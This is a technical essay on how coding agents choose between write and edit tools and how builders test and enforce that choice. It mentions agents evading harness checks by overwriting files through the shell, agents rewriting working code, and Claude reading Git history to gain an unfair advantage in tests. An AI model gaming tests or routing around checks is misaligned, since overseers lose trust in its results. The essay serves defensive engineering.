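The models tended to prefer separate arguments to a single object containing them all. In a task to report a software issue, they picked the version with separate arguments in at least 93% of trials. Argument names also mattered if they suggested the wrong kind of input. Renaming an email tool's `to` argument to `recipient_id` cut the tool's share of picks to between 1% and 10%, probably because the new name suggested an account number. Renaming it to `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. Adding the same explanation to both versions of the argument removed the penalty for `recipient_id`.

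This seems to conflict with BiasBusters, where Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling only the arguments' descriptions had the smallest effect. But they left the arguments' names and structure intact, while Li and colleagues changed both. The two results are compatible if models rely mainly on names and structure to judge what a tool accepts.

### How far the results apply to write and edit tools

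All three studies mostly compared tools that could do the same job. Write and edit tools do different jobs, so how far the results apply to them depends on the task.

An ordinary edit tool can't create a new file. A request for one resembles the request for an email copy, where only one tool could meet the requirement. The order of the tools and the wording of their descriptions should matter little here, provided the descriptions make the difference clear.

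A two-line change to a long file is different because either tool can produce the right result, though the edit is the better choice. The closest comparison is another exploratory test by Wang, which used a task that called for broad web search. One tool had sales language in its description but returned only five results, while the other returned ten. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the weaker tool in 75% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 28%. Tool design may therefore have the most influence on small changes to existing files, where an unnecessary rewrite does the most harm.

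If the preference for separate arguments extends to file tools, it could also lead some models to choose writes over edits when the edit tool has a more complex schema. A write tool usually takes two plain strings. Claude Code's edit tool also takes plain strings, but Zed's and Pi's take a list of objects. The effect on tool choice is conjecture, but a builder can test it by offering the same edit tool with both schemas.

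The weak effect of tool names is less likely to carry over to file tools, because models may favour those that appeared in their training. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on text about one language-detection service, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A familiar name such as `str_replace_based_edit_tool` may therefore affect the choice more than an unfamiliar name for a weather service does.

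A builder who adds a long explanation to the write tool's description to prevent misuse might lead models to choose the tool more often. In the study by Li and colleagues, explaining a tool's arguments or results often made models more likely to pick it, and never clearly less likely. Li and colleagues did not test warnings, so a clear instruction to use the edit tool for existing files may well have the intended effect.

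The conditions also differed from a real coding session. Li and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, offered at most five tools, and sent single requests without running the tool calls the models made. A coding agent may have dozens of tools and a long record of earlier calls. After ten successful edits, that record might influence the next call more than the order of the tool list does.

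### What a direct experiment would need

A direct experiment would sample the next call many times from the same decision points and change only the tool list. Four versions would separate the main parts of Zed's change:

| Version | Tools | Guidance in the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A | One tool with a mode | Prefer editing if the file exists |
| B | Two tools | The same guidance as A |
| C | Two tools | Zed's new references from each tool to the other |
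| D | Two tools | None |

Comparing A with B measures the effect of splitting the tool and simplifying its schema. Comparing B with C measures the effect of the new wording, and comparing C with D shows whether that wording helps. For version A, the script would score the `mode` field instead of the tool name. It should also count malformed calls separately, because a simpler schema could reduce them without changing the model's choice between a write and an edit.

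A larger experiment could vary several features of the two-tool design together. Two options each for the names, the descriptions, the edit tool's schema and the tool order make 2⁴ = 16 tool lists. Trying each list once at 50 decision points takes 800 calls per model. Li and colleagues used a similar design with 32 combinations and 50 requests, or 1,600 trials per model. This design can reveal combined effects, such as an order that matters only when the descriptions contain no guidance on which tool to choose.

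A test of a new tool description should include small changes to long files, new files and explicit requests to overwrite a file. Suppose the new description cuts the share of small changes made with the write tool from 10% to 2%, but raises the share of requested overwrites made with the edit tool from 5% to 40%. A test with only small changes would show an improvement, although the model has only become less likely to use the write tool, even when it should.

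Some decision points should come from long sessions, including ones where an edit has just failed, because a design that works on the first request may not work after an error. The shell and the agent's other usual tools should stay available, since the model might otherwise seem to prefer edits when its usual alternative is missing. The script has to check how much old text each edit replaces, so that whole-file rewrites made through the edit tool don't count as successes.

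## Writing guidance for the agent and enforcing it

A builder can also state the rule about file tools in the system prompt. Users can state it in an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to every session. The model may ignore the rule in either place. The harness can refuse a call that breaks the rule, but the agent may then look for another way to make the same change.

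### The rules in three products

Three published prompts show how builders word such rules. *Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces the prompt Claude Code used with the Sonnet 4.5 model on 9 December 2025. *Leaked Prompts*, despite its title, was published by Zed itself and contains the company's open-source prompt. The prompt is undated but mentions the `write_file` tool, which Zed added in May 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends a prompt to developers who build their own harness around GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was still publishing the guide in September 2026.

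| Subject | Claude Code, December 2025 | Zed, May 2026 or later | Codex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New files | "ALWAYS prefer editing an existing file to creating a new one" | No rule | No rule |
| Size of a change | "Only make changes that are directly requested or clearly necessary" | "Changes should be minimal and focused on the task" | "batch logical edits together" |
| Choice of tool | "Edit for editing instead of sed/awk, and Write for creating files" | "Use file tools for reading and editing files" | "Try to use apply_patch for single file edits" |
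| Other people's changes | No rule | "Do not overwrite, remove, or revert changes you did not make" | "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make" |

None of these lines clearly forbids a whole-file write to an existing file. The first Claude Code rule is about the choice between editing an existing file and creating a new one. For the timeout request, it rules out creating `client_v2.py`, but it allows a write call that replaces `client.py`, because that call creates no new file.

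The Claude Code line on Edit and Write comes closer, but it is meant to keep the model from using shell commands. It assigns Write to new files and doesn't say which tool to use when most of an existing file must change. Anthropic's tool manual fills this gap by saying that Claude uses Edit for partial changes. The Write tool's description may include this rule too, but the published text covers only the system prompt.

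If the patch tool "does not work well", the Codex prompt allows the model to explore other options, which could include a shell command or a full rewrite. The prompt also recommends scripts for jobs such as replacing a string across a codebase. Because a patch can remove every line of a file, a model can follow the rule on `apply_patch` and still change more than it should.

Zed's guidance on choosing between its two tools is only in the tool descriptions. Its prompt does tell the model not to reread a file after changing it, because a failed call returns an error. This saves tokens, but the model may miss changes that a formatter made after the edit. In Sweep's JetBrains agent, such changes caused many of the later edits to fail.

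### A rule that covers overwriting

A rule against unnecessary rewrites has to mention existing files, name the tool and list the exceptions. This version follows the limits worked out earlier for cost and damage:

```text
To change part of an existing file, use edit. Replace only the function or
block that the task concerns. Send all edits to one file in one response.
```

An agent should use write on an existing file only if the user asked it to replace the whole file, less than about half of the text will stay the same, or the task needs more than about 20 separate edits.

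Before you overwrite a file, read all of its current contents. Keep every
line that the task does not change.

If an edit fails, read that part of the file again and retry. Do not use a
shell command to get around a failed edit.
```

The exceptions matter because a model that follows a flat ban on overwriting could turn a full restructuring into dozens of small edits. OpenAI warns about this habit in its prompt, calling it "thrashing with many tiny patches". The limit of 20 edits comes from an example with a 400-line file and a 20% failure rate, so a builder should adjust it.

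The rule has no exception for short files. Rewriting a twelve-line file is usually harmless, but an edit is also acceptable there, so omitting the exception has almost no downside and keeps the text shorter. The last paragraph covers the fallback after a failed edit. Nobody has measured the effect of this wording, so it is a starting point for an experiment.

### How Anthropic changed its wording

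Anthropic softened many of Claude Code's rules in September 2025, when it released version 2.0 with Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the text before and after. The system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, and the text about the tools from 869 to 851.

The article describes the pattern as "MUST" becoming "should". In version 1.x, for example, the model "MUST" answer in fewer than four lines, while version 2.0 describes a concise answer as generally fewer than four lines. A ban on searching with `find` and `grep` became advice to avoid them, along with `sed`, unless the user asks for them or the task needs them. Anthropic also deleted a section on following the conventions of the surrounding code. But the rules for Git became stricter, with new bans on destructive commands and forced changes to the main branch.

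The rule about new files was just as strict in December, with "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" both still in it. But Anthropic removed the MultiEdit tool, which made several edits in one call. Claude can instead send several Edit calls in one response. If it sends them one at a time, the extra passes can make rewriting the whole file more efficient.

According to the article, Anthropic probably removed some rules because training had already taught the model to follow them. This is a guess, and the softer wording doesn't prove that the older, stricter wording had stopped working.

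Anthropic has since published two measured results. The first concerns the April 2026 instruction that limited the length of messages. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. Staff later removed lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of tests, and one test showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt. Because an instruction about message length affected code quality, a builder who adds a rule about file tools should also check whether the agent still completes its tasks.

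The second result suggests that shorter prompts may be better. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Willison reports from a conversation with the Claude Code team that adding examples to the system prompt is no longer best practice for recent models. OpenAI (2025) had already warned that too much prompting can reduce quality with GPT-5-Codex.

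These results don't mean that a rule about overwriting is useless, since tests of whether a program works don't detect over-editing.

The closest measurement of a rule about file tools comes from a September 2025 change to OpenAI's Codex, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex repository. The developer who updated the prompt estimated that the model had been making 22% of its file edits without calling `apply_patch` directly. After the update, the developer found no such edits, apart from a few calls to the patch program through the shell when less than 10% of the model's context was left.

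A few lines of text had a large effect on the choice of file tool. But the developer tried only three scenarios and described the 22% as an estimate because the model edited files in so many ways. The figures also don't measure the size of the changes.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scored how well 12 models followed 256 rules in 60 coding tasks. The models followed 90.6% of the rules that expressed a preference and 76.0% of those that required or forbade something. Softer wording may not be the cause of the higher rate, because the rules also differed in content, and a preference often matches what the model would do anyway.

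Huang and colleagues tried to control for models' default behavior by withholding rules and recording what the models did. The 12 models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against the default. A tester who finds that an agent obeys "use edit for small changes" should therefore remove the rule and check whether the agent uses edits just as often. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.2 helped judge most of the answers, and a different judge agreed with it in only 62.1% of the cases compared.

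### Where the rule goes

The place of a rule can matter as much as its wording. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues put conflicting rules in two places and recorded which one the model followed. They swapped the rules between places so that the content of a rule could not decide the outcome. The table gives the average rank of each place, where a lower number means that its rule won more often:

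| Place | Average rank |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 |
| Project instruction file | 2.22 |
| User's request | 2.22 |
| Tool description | 3.78 |
| Skill description (instructions for a reusable procedure) | 4.56 |

This result favours the system prompt over the tool description if a builder can put the rule in only one place. The evidence is modest because the 916 runs covered nine older models and four pairs of rules, and only six of the models individually showed the same order. The experiment tested only conflicts, so it does not show whether repeating a rule in both places helps.

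Repeating a rule also makes it harder to maintain, because someone has to update every copy. After the builder splits the tool in two, a project file might still include the old instruction to set `mode` to `edit`, and the agent would then receive conflicting instructions.

### What an outdated instruction file can do

Developers seldom update instruction files. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers never modified 73.8% of such files after first saving them. Xu and Wu's own experiment shows that an outdated file can lead an agent to rewrite working code.

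The experiment used 40 small, purpose-built Python projects, each with an instruction file, passing tests and a request for a new feature. In every project, the instruction file specified one set of conventions while the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` where the code used the `logging` module. There were 16 kinds of convention, and each was tested in both directions, with some files specifying `logging` where the code used `print`, so a general preference for `logging` could not decide the result.

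Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if the documentation and the code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency in its final reply. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex) with GPT-6 Sol twice on each project, with and without the sentence, for a total of 320 runs, or 80 for each agent in each condition.

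| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, both agents mostly followed the outdated file. Claude Code noticed the conflict in nearly every run and still wrote its new code in the old style. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it also changed the existing code to match the file. When Xu and Wu restored the original tests after those 20 runs, the tests failed in 17. In one case, the agent had replaced a list of named constants called `Column` with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import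 it.

A run counted as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from Python files that existed before the run, whichever tool the agent used. The measure therefore captures overly broad changes rather than whole-file writes. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from nine files, roughly 22 per file, which an agent could have done with ordinary patches.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how models learn to rank their inputs. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions more weight than tool output, so that text hidden in a web page or file cannot take control of the agent. As a result, an outdated line in the instruction file also gets more weight than the code.

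The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the models obeyed a clear instruction about this exact conflict. Putting the same sentence in a tool result would help separate the two explanations. Claude Code's harness introduces the file with "you MUST follow them exactly as written", but this emphasis doesn't seem necessary, because Codex CLI adds no such text and followed the file even more often.

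General advice to respect existing code may not be enough. OpenAI's recommended Codex prompt already contains the line "Conform to the codebase conventions", although that prompt is for an older model and Xu and Wu may have tested a version without the line. Xu and Wu's sentence differs by stating which source takes precedence.

The sentence removed only one reason for rewriting. It contains no rule about file tools, so it probably wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting a file after a failed edit. It could also do harm when the instruction file is right and the code is old. If a team is moving from `print` to `logging` and has updated only the instruction file, an agent given this sentence would keep writing `print`. All 40 projects had an outdated instruction file and correct code, so the study does not measure that risk.

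### A test with four conditions

To find out whether guidance changes the choice of tool, a tester can put the rule in the system prompt, in the write tool's description, in both or in neither. The tools and the decision points stay the same in all four conditions. The results below are invented:

| Rule in system prompt | Rule in tool description | Small changes made with a write | Requested overwrites made with edits |
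|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12% | 4% |
| Yes | No | 4% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | 3% | 22% |

The third column shows the errors that the rule should prevent. To find the average effect of each place, the tester compares the pairs of conditions that differ only there:

System prompt: [(12 − 4) + (7 − 3)] / 2 = 6 percentage points

Tool description: [(12 − 7) + (4 − 3)] / 2 = 3 percentage points

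In this example, the rule lowers the rate of unnecessary writes by 8 points when it is only in the system prompt, 5 points when it is only in the description, and 9 points when it is in both. Adding it to the description as well as the system prompt therefore prevents only one more unnecessary write in 100, and it raises the share of requested overwrites made with edits from 10% to 22%. The builder should use the system prompt alone, even though the averages alone would suggest using both. Real differences of a few points would need many runs to confirm.

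Testing without the rule shows the model's default behavior. If the model already uses edits for 99% of small changes, the rule can improve almost nothing, and a high score with it in place is weak evidence that the rule works. To measure the default, the tester must first remove any similar guidance from the rest of the prompt, including lines that the harness adds for each tool.

The comparison also needs the rule to be worded the same way in both places. Even then, the longer tool description could itself affect the choice, since models in experiments by Li and colleagues often favoured tools with fuller descriptions. A neutral sentence of the same length can control for this by taking the rule's place in the other conditions.

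The tester can reuse the small changes, new files and requested overwrites from the test of tool design, and add two tasks. One is a restructuring that leaves little of the old text. The other requires 30 different changes spread through a long file. Either tool is acceptable for the second task, so the tester should run it to the end and count the edits and passes. If the rule moves the agent from one write to 30 edits in 30 passes, the extra work will not show up in the count of wrong tool choices.

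Decision points from late in a session are especially useful here because the few lapses after the Codex update came when the model had little context left. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) suggests other factors to vary. It tests whether the size of an instruction file, a rule's position in it, the number of files or a contradictory rule affects how often agents obey. It also tests how obedience changes as an agent writes more code.

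### What the harness can enforce

A rule in the prompt changes how likely a wrong call is, while a check in the harness can stop the call. The main checks each have a gap and a cost:

| Check | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require a read before a write | A careless rewrite of a file that the agent has read | An extra call and more text in the prompt |
| Refuse a write if the file has changed since the read | Copying errors and unwanted deletions | Another read after every outside change, even a harmless one |
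| Ask the user for permission | Losses that the user does not notice | The user's time and attention |
| Reject calls that remove many lines | Small losses, and deletions spread over several calls | Delays to deletions that the user wants |

Anthropic has relaxed the first check for newer models. Before version 2.1.228 of Claude Code, every model had to read an existing file before overwriting it. Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models still have to do this. Newer models can overwrite a file they haven't read if the Read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't require the user's permission.

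Every model must still read the file in two cases. The first is when the file is a Jupyter notebook, which mixes code with its results. The second is when Claude Code showed only part of the file because it was too long to show at once. Requiring a read in the second case guards against writes based on a partial view.

The requirement to read a file before overwriting it is easy to satisfy in other cases, because viewing commands such as `grep` count as a read. By the documented rules, an agent could search `client.py` for `TIMEOUT`, see one line, and then pass the check for a whole-file write.

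The second check prevents lost updates. When the agent reads a file, the harness can save a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Before a write, it computes the hash again. If the developer has changed the error message in `client.py` since the agent read it, the hashes won't match, and the harness refuses the write and tells the agent to read the file again. A hash works better than the time of the last save because it stays the same when a save changes nothing, but a formatter that runs on every save will still cause refusals.

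Claude Code is more flexible about edits. Since version 2.1.208, it accepts an edit to a file that has changed since the model read it, provided the old text still matches exactly, the match is unambiguous and the file needs no permission to read. Earlier versions refused such edits. The result includes a note that the file has other changes, so that the model can reread it if later edits depend on the surrounding code. For the Write tool, Anthropic's manual lists only the requirement to read the file first and doesn't mention files that have changed since then, so a builder who needs those files protected should test whether Write refuses to overwrite them.

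Permission prompts work only if the user reads them. In Claude Code's manual mode, both Edit and Write require permission, but sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, where a classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user. In the invented log of 200 file changes, a harness that prompted for every change would interrupt the user 200 times. If it prompted only for write calls to existing files, it would interrupt the user 15 times, and the user would be more likely to read each prompt.

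Claude Code's path rules can't distinguish Edit from Write, because a rule such as `Edit(/src/**)` covers both. Users can instead set up a hook, a command that runs when a certain event occurs, such as a tool call, and apply it to Write alone.

### Hooks that check the size of a change

A hook that runs before a write can compare the file on disk with the proposed contents and reject the call if too many lines would disappear. The central part is short:

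```python
from difflib import SequenceMatcher

def check(old_text, new_text, limit=20):
    old = old_text.splitlines()
    new = new_text.splitlines()
    changes = SequenceMatcher(None, old, new, autojunk=False).get_opcodes()
    removed = sum(end - start for kind, start, end, _, _ in changes
                  if kind in ('replace', 'delete'))
    if removed > limit:
        return (f'Rejected: this call removes {removed} of {len(old)} lines. '
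                'Read the file again and edit only what the task requires. '
                'If the user wants these lines removed, ask for approval.')
```

Replaced lines count as removed, as they do in an ordinary diff. This hook would have stopped a write that cut the Makefile from 110 lines to 31. It would accept a 400-line rewrite that changes only the two settings, because it counts removed lines regardless of which tool made the change. It would also accept the write that loses the last line of `client.py`, so a large limit offers little protection against small copying errors.

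A limit on the lines removed per call can miss a large total spread over several calls. The median rewrite in Xu and Wu removed about 22 lines per file, which is barely over this limit, so an agent that split the changes to each file into several patches would stay under it. Adding up the removed lines over the whole task would catch such changes, but would also interrupt more legitimate work.

The error message should include the next step because the model will treat it as guidance. Under Claude Code's December 2025 prompt, the model had to treat feedback from hooks as if it came from the user and, if a hook blocked a call, see whether it could adjust its actions. If the message only refuses the write, the model could adjust by sending the same contents through the shell.

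*I Benchmarked 5 File Editing Strategies for AI Coding Agents* describes edit-guard, a hook that Aksan wrote after finding lines missing from files that Claude Code had changed. The hook runs after each Edit or Write call, so any damage is already on disk when its warning appears. It flags unexpected changes in the number of lines after a write, along with empty blocks and repeated patterns that suggest lost text. It can miss a rewrite that replaces ten useful lines with ten others, because the number of lines stays the same.

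The hook also warns the agent after three consecutive edits to the same file and blocks it at five. This limit discourages targeted edits more than rewrites, because a task with six small changes would reach it even if every edit was correct. The agent would then need a script, a patch or a whole-file write.

Aksan chose this limit after comparing the cost of several methods. The benchmark had 20 scenarios with files of 378 and 1,053 lines. These are the results for ten changes in the longer file:

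| Method | Tokens | Time | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell script with `sed` | 7,000 | 10 seconds | 2 |
| Patch file | 8,500 | 12 seconds | 2 |
| Separate edits, in either direction | 25,000 | 65 seconds | 11 |
| Whole-file write | 43,000 | 50 seconds | 2 |

He recommends an edit for one or two changes and a script for six or more. The edits look slow partly because each change was made in a separate call, and sending them together might have saved much of the time. More importantly, the article gives no figures for how often each method produced the right file. The `sed` script is fast because the file's contents never pass through the model, but a faulty pattern can fail without an error or damage several places at once.

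### The push towards the shell

Every check on the write tool gives agents more reason to use the shell, because a shell command can replace the same file without passing the check. Agents already turn to the shell after failed edits, as Varun's records of Pi show. An agent could also delete a file with `rm` and recreate it with a write call, which a hook that checks only writes to existing files would allow.

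Hooks can inspect shell commands too. Anthropic advises users to cover both Bash and PowerShell, the two shell tools in Claude Code. But a command such as `python fix.py` doesn't show which files it will change, and a hook that rejects every command it can't interpret would block tests and builds.

Another option is to restrict what the shell can change. Zed can run commands in a sandbox, which limits their permissions. The project's folders normally stay writable, so a command can still overwrite `client.py`. The sandbox protects the `.git` folder, where Git keeps earlier versions, so the user can recover anything already committed. Making the whole project read-only would stop shell edits, but it would also stop formatters and any build that saves its output in the project.

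The most general check compares the project's files before and after each shell command and applies the same limit on removed lines to every file that changed. This works for `sed`, `rm` and `python fix.py`, but it takes extra time and storage for each command. If a command exceeds the limit, the harness should show the user the difference before restoring anything, because an automatic restore would erase any change the user saved while the command was running.

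## Building a test of one tool choice

A new tool description, rule or hook is worth keeping only if it changes what the agent does. A mechanical test takes the fewest resources to check this, because code scores it by fixed rules, with no person or model judging the answer, and it doesn't have to run a whole task. A test of one tool choice puts the model at a single decision point, samples its next response, and checks the tool calls and their effect on the files.

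Full benchmarks are poor tests of a single tool choice. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describes teams that see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why. When the score drops on a test of one decision, the team can see which behaviour changed.

### The procedure

1. Pick one decision point, preferably from a session in which the agent chose wrongly.
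2. Seed a throwaway folder with the files that the task involves.
3. Fix the conversation up to the decision point, including earlier tool calls and their results.
4. Offer the model its full normal set of tools and the real system prompt.
5. Sample the model's next response.
6. Read every tool call in the response.
7. Check the tool names and the arguments.
8. Run the calls in the throwaway folder.
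9. Compare the files with what the task called for.

The second step matters because files left over from an earlier run can reveal the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining the Git history of previous attempts. Each run therefore needs a new folder, and any Git history in it should stop before the fix.

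The safest source for the third step is a real log from the same model. If the harness normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the test should do so too. Leaving that reasoning out reduced malformed edits in Ronacher's experiments, so a test that omits it could understate how often an agent makes them.

The harness may also keep its own record of which files the agent has read. If the conversation contains a read that never took place in the throwaway folder, a harness that requires a read before an edit will reject a correct edit. Rerunning the earlier calls in that folder avoids this and guarantees that their results match the seeded files.

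### Zed's two tests

The May 2026 commit by Fenner and Brandt, which split Zed's file tool in two, includes two tests that mostly follow this procedure:

| | Creating a file | Overwriting a file |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Create a third todo file. Write 'todo' inside it." | Overwrite `root/notes.txt` so that it contains exactly "new notes" |
| Earlier conversation | The assistant lists the folder and sees `TODO`, `TODO2` and `new.txt` | None |
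| Seeded files | None | `notes.txt`, with two lines of old notes |
| Correct path | `root/TODO3` | `root/notes.txt` |
| Correct contents | `todo` | `new notes` |

Each test runs 100 times, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default. The model receives all of Zed's built-in tools and a system prompt made from Zed's real template, without any user instructions. The files exist only in a simulated in-memory file system. The test turns off automatic formatting and the setting that adds a line break at the end of a file, so the editor can't alter the text after the model writes it.

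The code reads the model's response as it arrives and stops at the first complete `write_file` call. If the response ends without one, the run fails, and the error message includes the start of any text the model wrote instead. Otherwise the code runs the call in the simulated file system, then checks that the path is correct and that the resulting text matches the correct text character for character.

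The first weakness is that the code ignores every other tool call in the response. A run would pass if the model sent a correct `write_file` call for `notes.txt` along with a shell command that deletes another file. It would also pass if the model sent a second `write_file` call to the wrong path, because the code has stopped checking by then.

The other weakness is a mistake in the conversation for the first test. The user asks for a file with the word "todo" in it, but in the prewritten turn the assistant promises to create "a third empty todo file". A model that follows that plan would create an empty file and fail the test. The commit deletes an older test in which the user did ask for an empty file, and the new test reuses the older test's assistant turn with one word changed.

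The exact comparison can also reject a reasonable answer in the first test. Many programmers end every text file with a line break, and the request doesn't rule that out, but `todo` followed by a line break fails. The exact comparison is fair in the second test because the user specifies the exact contents.

The code labels both wrong answers and failed connections `Error`, so someone has to read the messages to find out which failures came from the model. It is also meant to try up to 20 times when the model's server is overloaded, but it converts the error to plain text before the retry code checks the error's type, so the retries appear never to happen.

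Because `write_file` is the correct choice in both tests, an agent that used it for every change would pass them. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app and built tests with some questions that called for a search and others that Claude should answer from memory. Anthropic warns that a team testing only the first kind could end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

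### The missing counterpart

The counterpart is a two-line fix in a 400-line file, where a write call must fail. The seeded project contains a longer version of `client.py`, with these settings near the top:

```python
TIMEOUT = 30        # line 41
RETRIES = 3         # line 42

POOL_TIMEOUT = 30   # line 44
```

The comments are for the reader and are not in the file. The project also contains `legacy/client.py`, an old copy with the same two settings, so the test can catch an edit to the wrong file. The third setting is included so that the text `TIMEOUT = 30` occurs twice in the file, which makes an edit that quotes only that text ambiguous.

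The conversation contains the request, a call that reads `client.py`, and the file's 400 lines as the result. The request is "In client.py, raise the timeout to 60 seconds and the number of retries to 5." It shouldn't add "and change nothing else" unless real users write that, because such instructions make models change less. The output limit must leave room for the whole file, or a write call may be cut off partway and look as if no call was made.

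This script scores one response. It uses the generic tool names from earlier, and `run` is a function that carries out a call in the throwaway folder:

```python
import ast

LIMIT = 20    # the most old lines that the edits may quote in total
WANTED = {41: 'TIMEOUT = 60', 42: 'RETRIES = 5'}

def files(root):
    return {p: p.read_bytes().decode() for p in root.rglob('*.py')}

def same_code(a, b):
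    try:
        return ast.dump(ast.parse(a)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(b))
    except SyntaxError:
        return False

def score(calls, root, run):
    root = root.resolve()
    target = root / 'client.py'
    start = now = files(root)
    quoted, other_route = 0, False

    for call in calls:
        args = call['arguments']
        if call['name'] == 'write':
            return 'fail: write call'
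        if call['name'] == 'edit':
            if (root / args['path']).resolve() != target:
                return 'fail: wrong path'
            if now.get(target, '').count(args['old_string']) != 1:
                return 'fail: old text not found exactly once'
            quoted += len(args['old_string'].splitlines())
            if quoted > LIMIT:
                return 'fail: edit too broad'
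        run(call)
        before, now = now, files(root)
        if call['name'] != 'edit' and now != before:
            other_route = True

    if now == start:
        return 'no change'
    old = start.pop(target).splitlines(True)
    new = now.pop(target, '').splitlines(True)
    if now != start or len(new) != len(old):
        return 'fail: other text changed'
    for number, (a, b) in enumerate(zip(old, new), 1):
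        if number in WANTED and not same_code(b, WANTED[number]):
            return 'fail: wrong value'
        if number not in WANTED and a != b:
            return 'fail: other text changed'
    return 'other route' if other_route else 'pass'
```

The loop checks each call before running it. Any write call fails, because the task needs neither a new file nor a new version of an old one. An edit must name the right file, and its old text must occur there exactly once. Together, the edits may quote at most 20 old lines, which is enough to cover the two settings with generous context, or a short function in a different task. Before the split, Zed gave the model stricter advice. In its tool description, it asked for only the lines in question, with extra context only if those lines weren't unique.

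After the last call, the script compares the Python files with their original versions. Every line of `client.py` except 41 and 42 must be unchanged, and so must every other Python file. A new Python file, such as `client_v2.py`, also counts as a change. The script ignores other file types because running the project's tests often creates temporary files.

A result of "no change" usually means that the model called a read-only tool, perhaps to look at the settings again. Zed's tests fail such a response, but rereading a file isn't a wrong choice. The tester can instead add the calls and results to the conversation and sample again, up to a limit such as five responses. If a response contains no tool call, the agent has stopped without doing the task, and the run fails.

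### Trying the checks on known calls

The script needs a test of its own before it scores any model. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for each task, meaning an answer known to be right that passes every check. Here it is an edit that quotes the two settings and replaces them. The table shows the reference and four other responses, each consisting of one call, along with the verdicts of two simpler checks:

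| Call | Is the tool `edit`? | Is the final `client.py` right? | Result from the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: `edit` that quotes the two settings | Yes | Yes | pass |
| `write` with all 400 lines, copied perfectly | No | Yes | fail: write call |
| `edit` that quotes all 400 lines, copied perfectly | Yes | Yes | fail: edit too broad |
| `edit` on `legacy/client.py` | Yes | No | fail: wrong path |
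| `sed -i '41s/30/60/; 42s/3/5/' client.py` in the shell | No | Yes | other route |

A test that checks only the tool name would pass an edit to the wrong file, and one that checks only the final file would pass a whole-file rewrite with the correct contents. A test that checks both would still pass an edit that quotes all 400 lines, so it also needs the limit on quoted lines.

The test needs to check the tool call because a whole-file rewrite can produce a correct file. At the copying error rate assumed earlier, a test of the final file alone would pass about 96% of 400-line rewrites, although each one risks introducing errors into 398 unrelated lines.

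The last call makes the correct edit in an unexpected way. It changes only two lines, so it isn't the overbroad change that the test is meant to detect. Whether it should pass depends on the product. Claude Code's prompt has included an instruction to use Edit instead of `sed`, and the call breaks that instruction. In an agent without such a rule, the call is arguably fine.

The script alone can't settle this, because it would also label a shell command that pastes in all 400 lines "other route". A person should read these commands, or the tester can add rules for the common ones.

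Counting each failure message separately distinguishes a wrong tool choice from a faulty edit. An edit that quotes only `TIMEOUT = 30` fails, but the model picked the right tool and would get an error that lets it try again. If a new tool description turns ten write calls into ten ambiguous edits, a single pass rate would show no improvement. *RGFC* (2026), a method for evaluating tool calls, also records whether the model named no tool, an unknown tool or a known one before it scores the arguments.

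### Matching arguments

Comparing arguments with those of the reference call is the simplest check, but it would reject many correct edits because different arguments can produce the same file. For example, a model can quote the two settings alone, quote them with a line of context on either side, or send one edit for each setting. How strict the comparison should be depends on what the argument does.

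The script should work out which file a path refers to before checking for an exact match, because `client.py`, `./client.py` and `/home/ana/project/client.py` can all be the same file. Zed's tests compare the path as the model wrote it, which is defensible because Zed's tool description requires every path to begin with the name of a project folder.

A test should handle whitespace the way the harness does. Zed's edit tool tolerates small spacing differences when it looks for the old text, so the exact count in the script above would fail some edits that Zed would apply. A tester of Zed should run the call and check the tool's error messages, which distinguish old text that matches nothing from old text that matches in several places. When checking the new text, a script can ignore spaces at the end of a line but never the indentation of Python code, because indentation changes what the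 program does.

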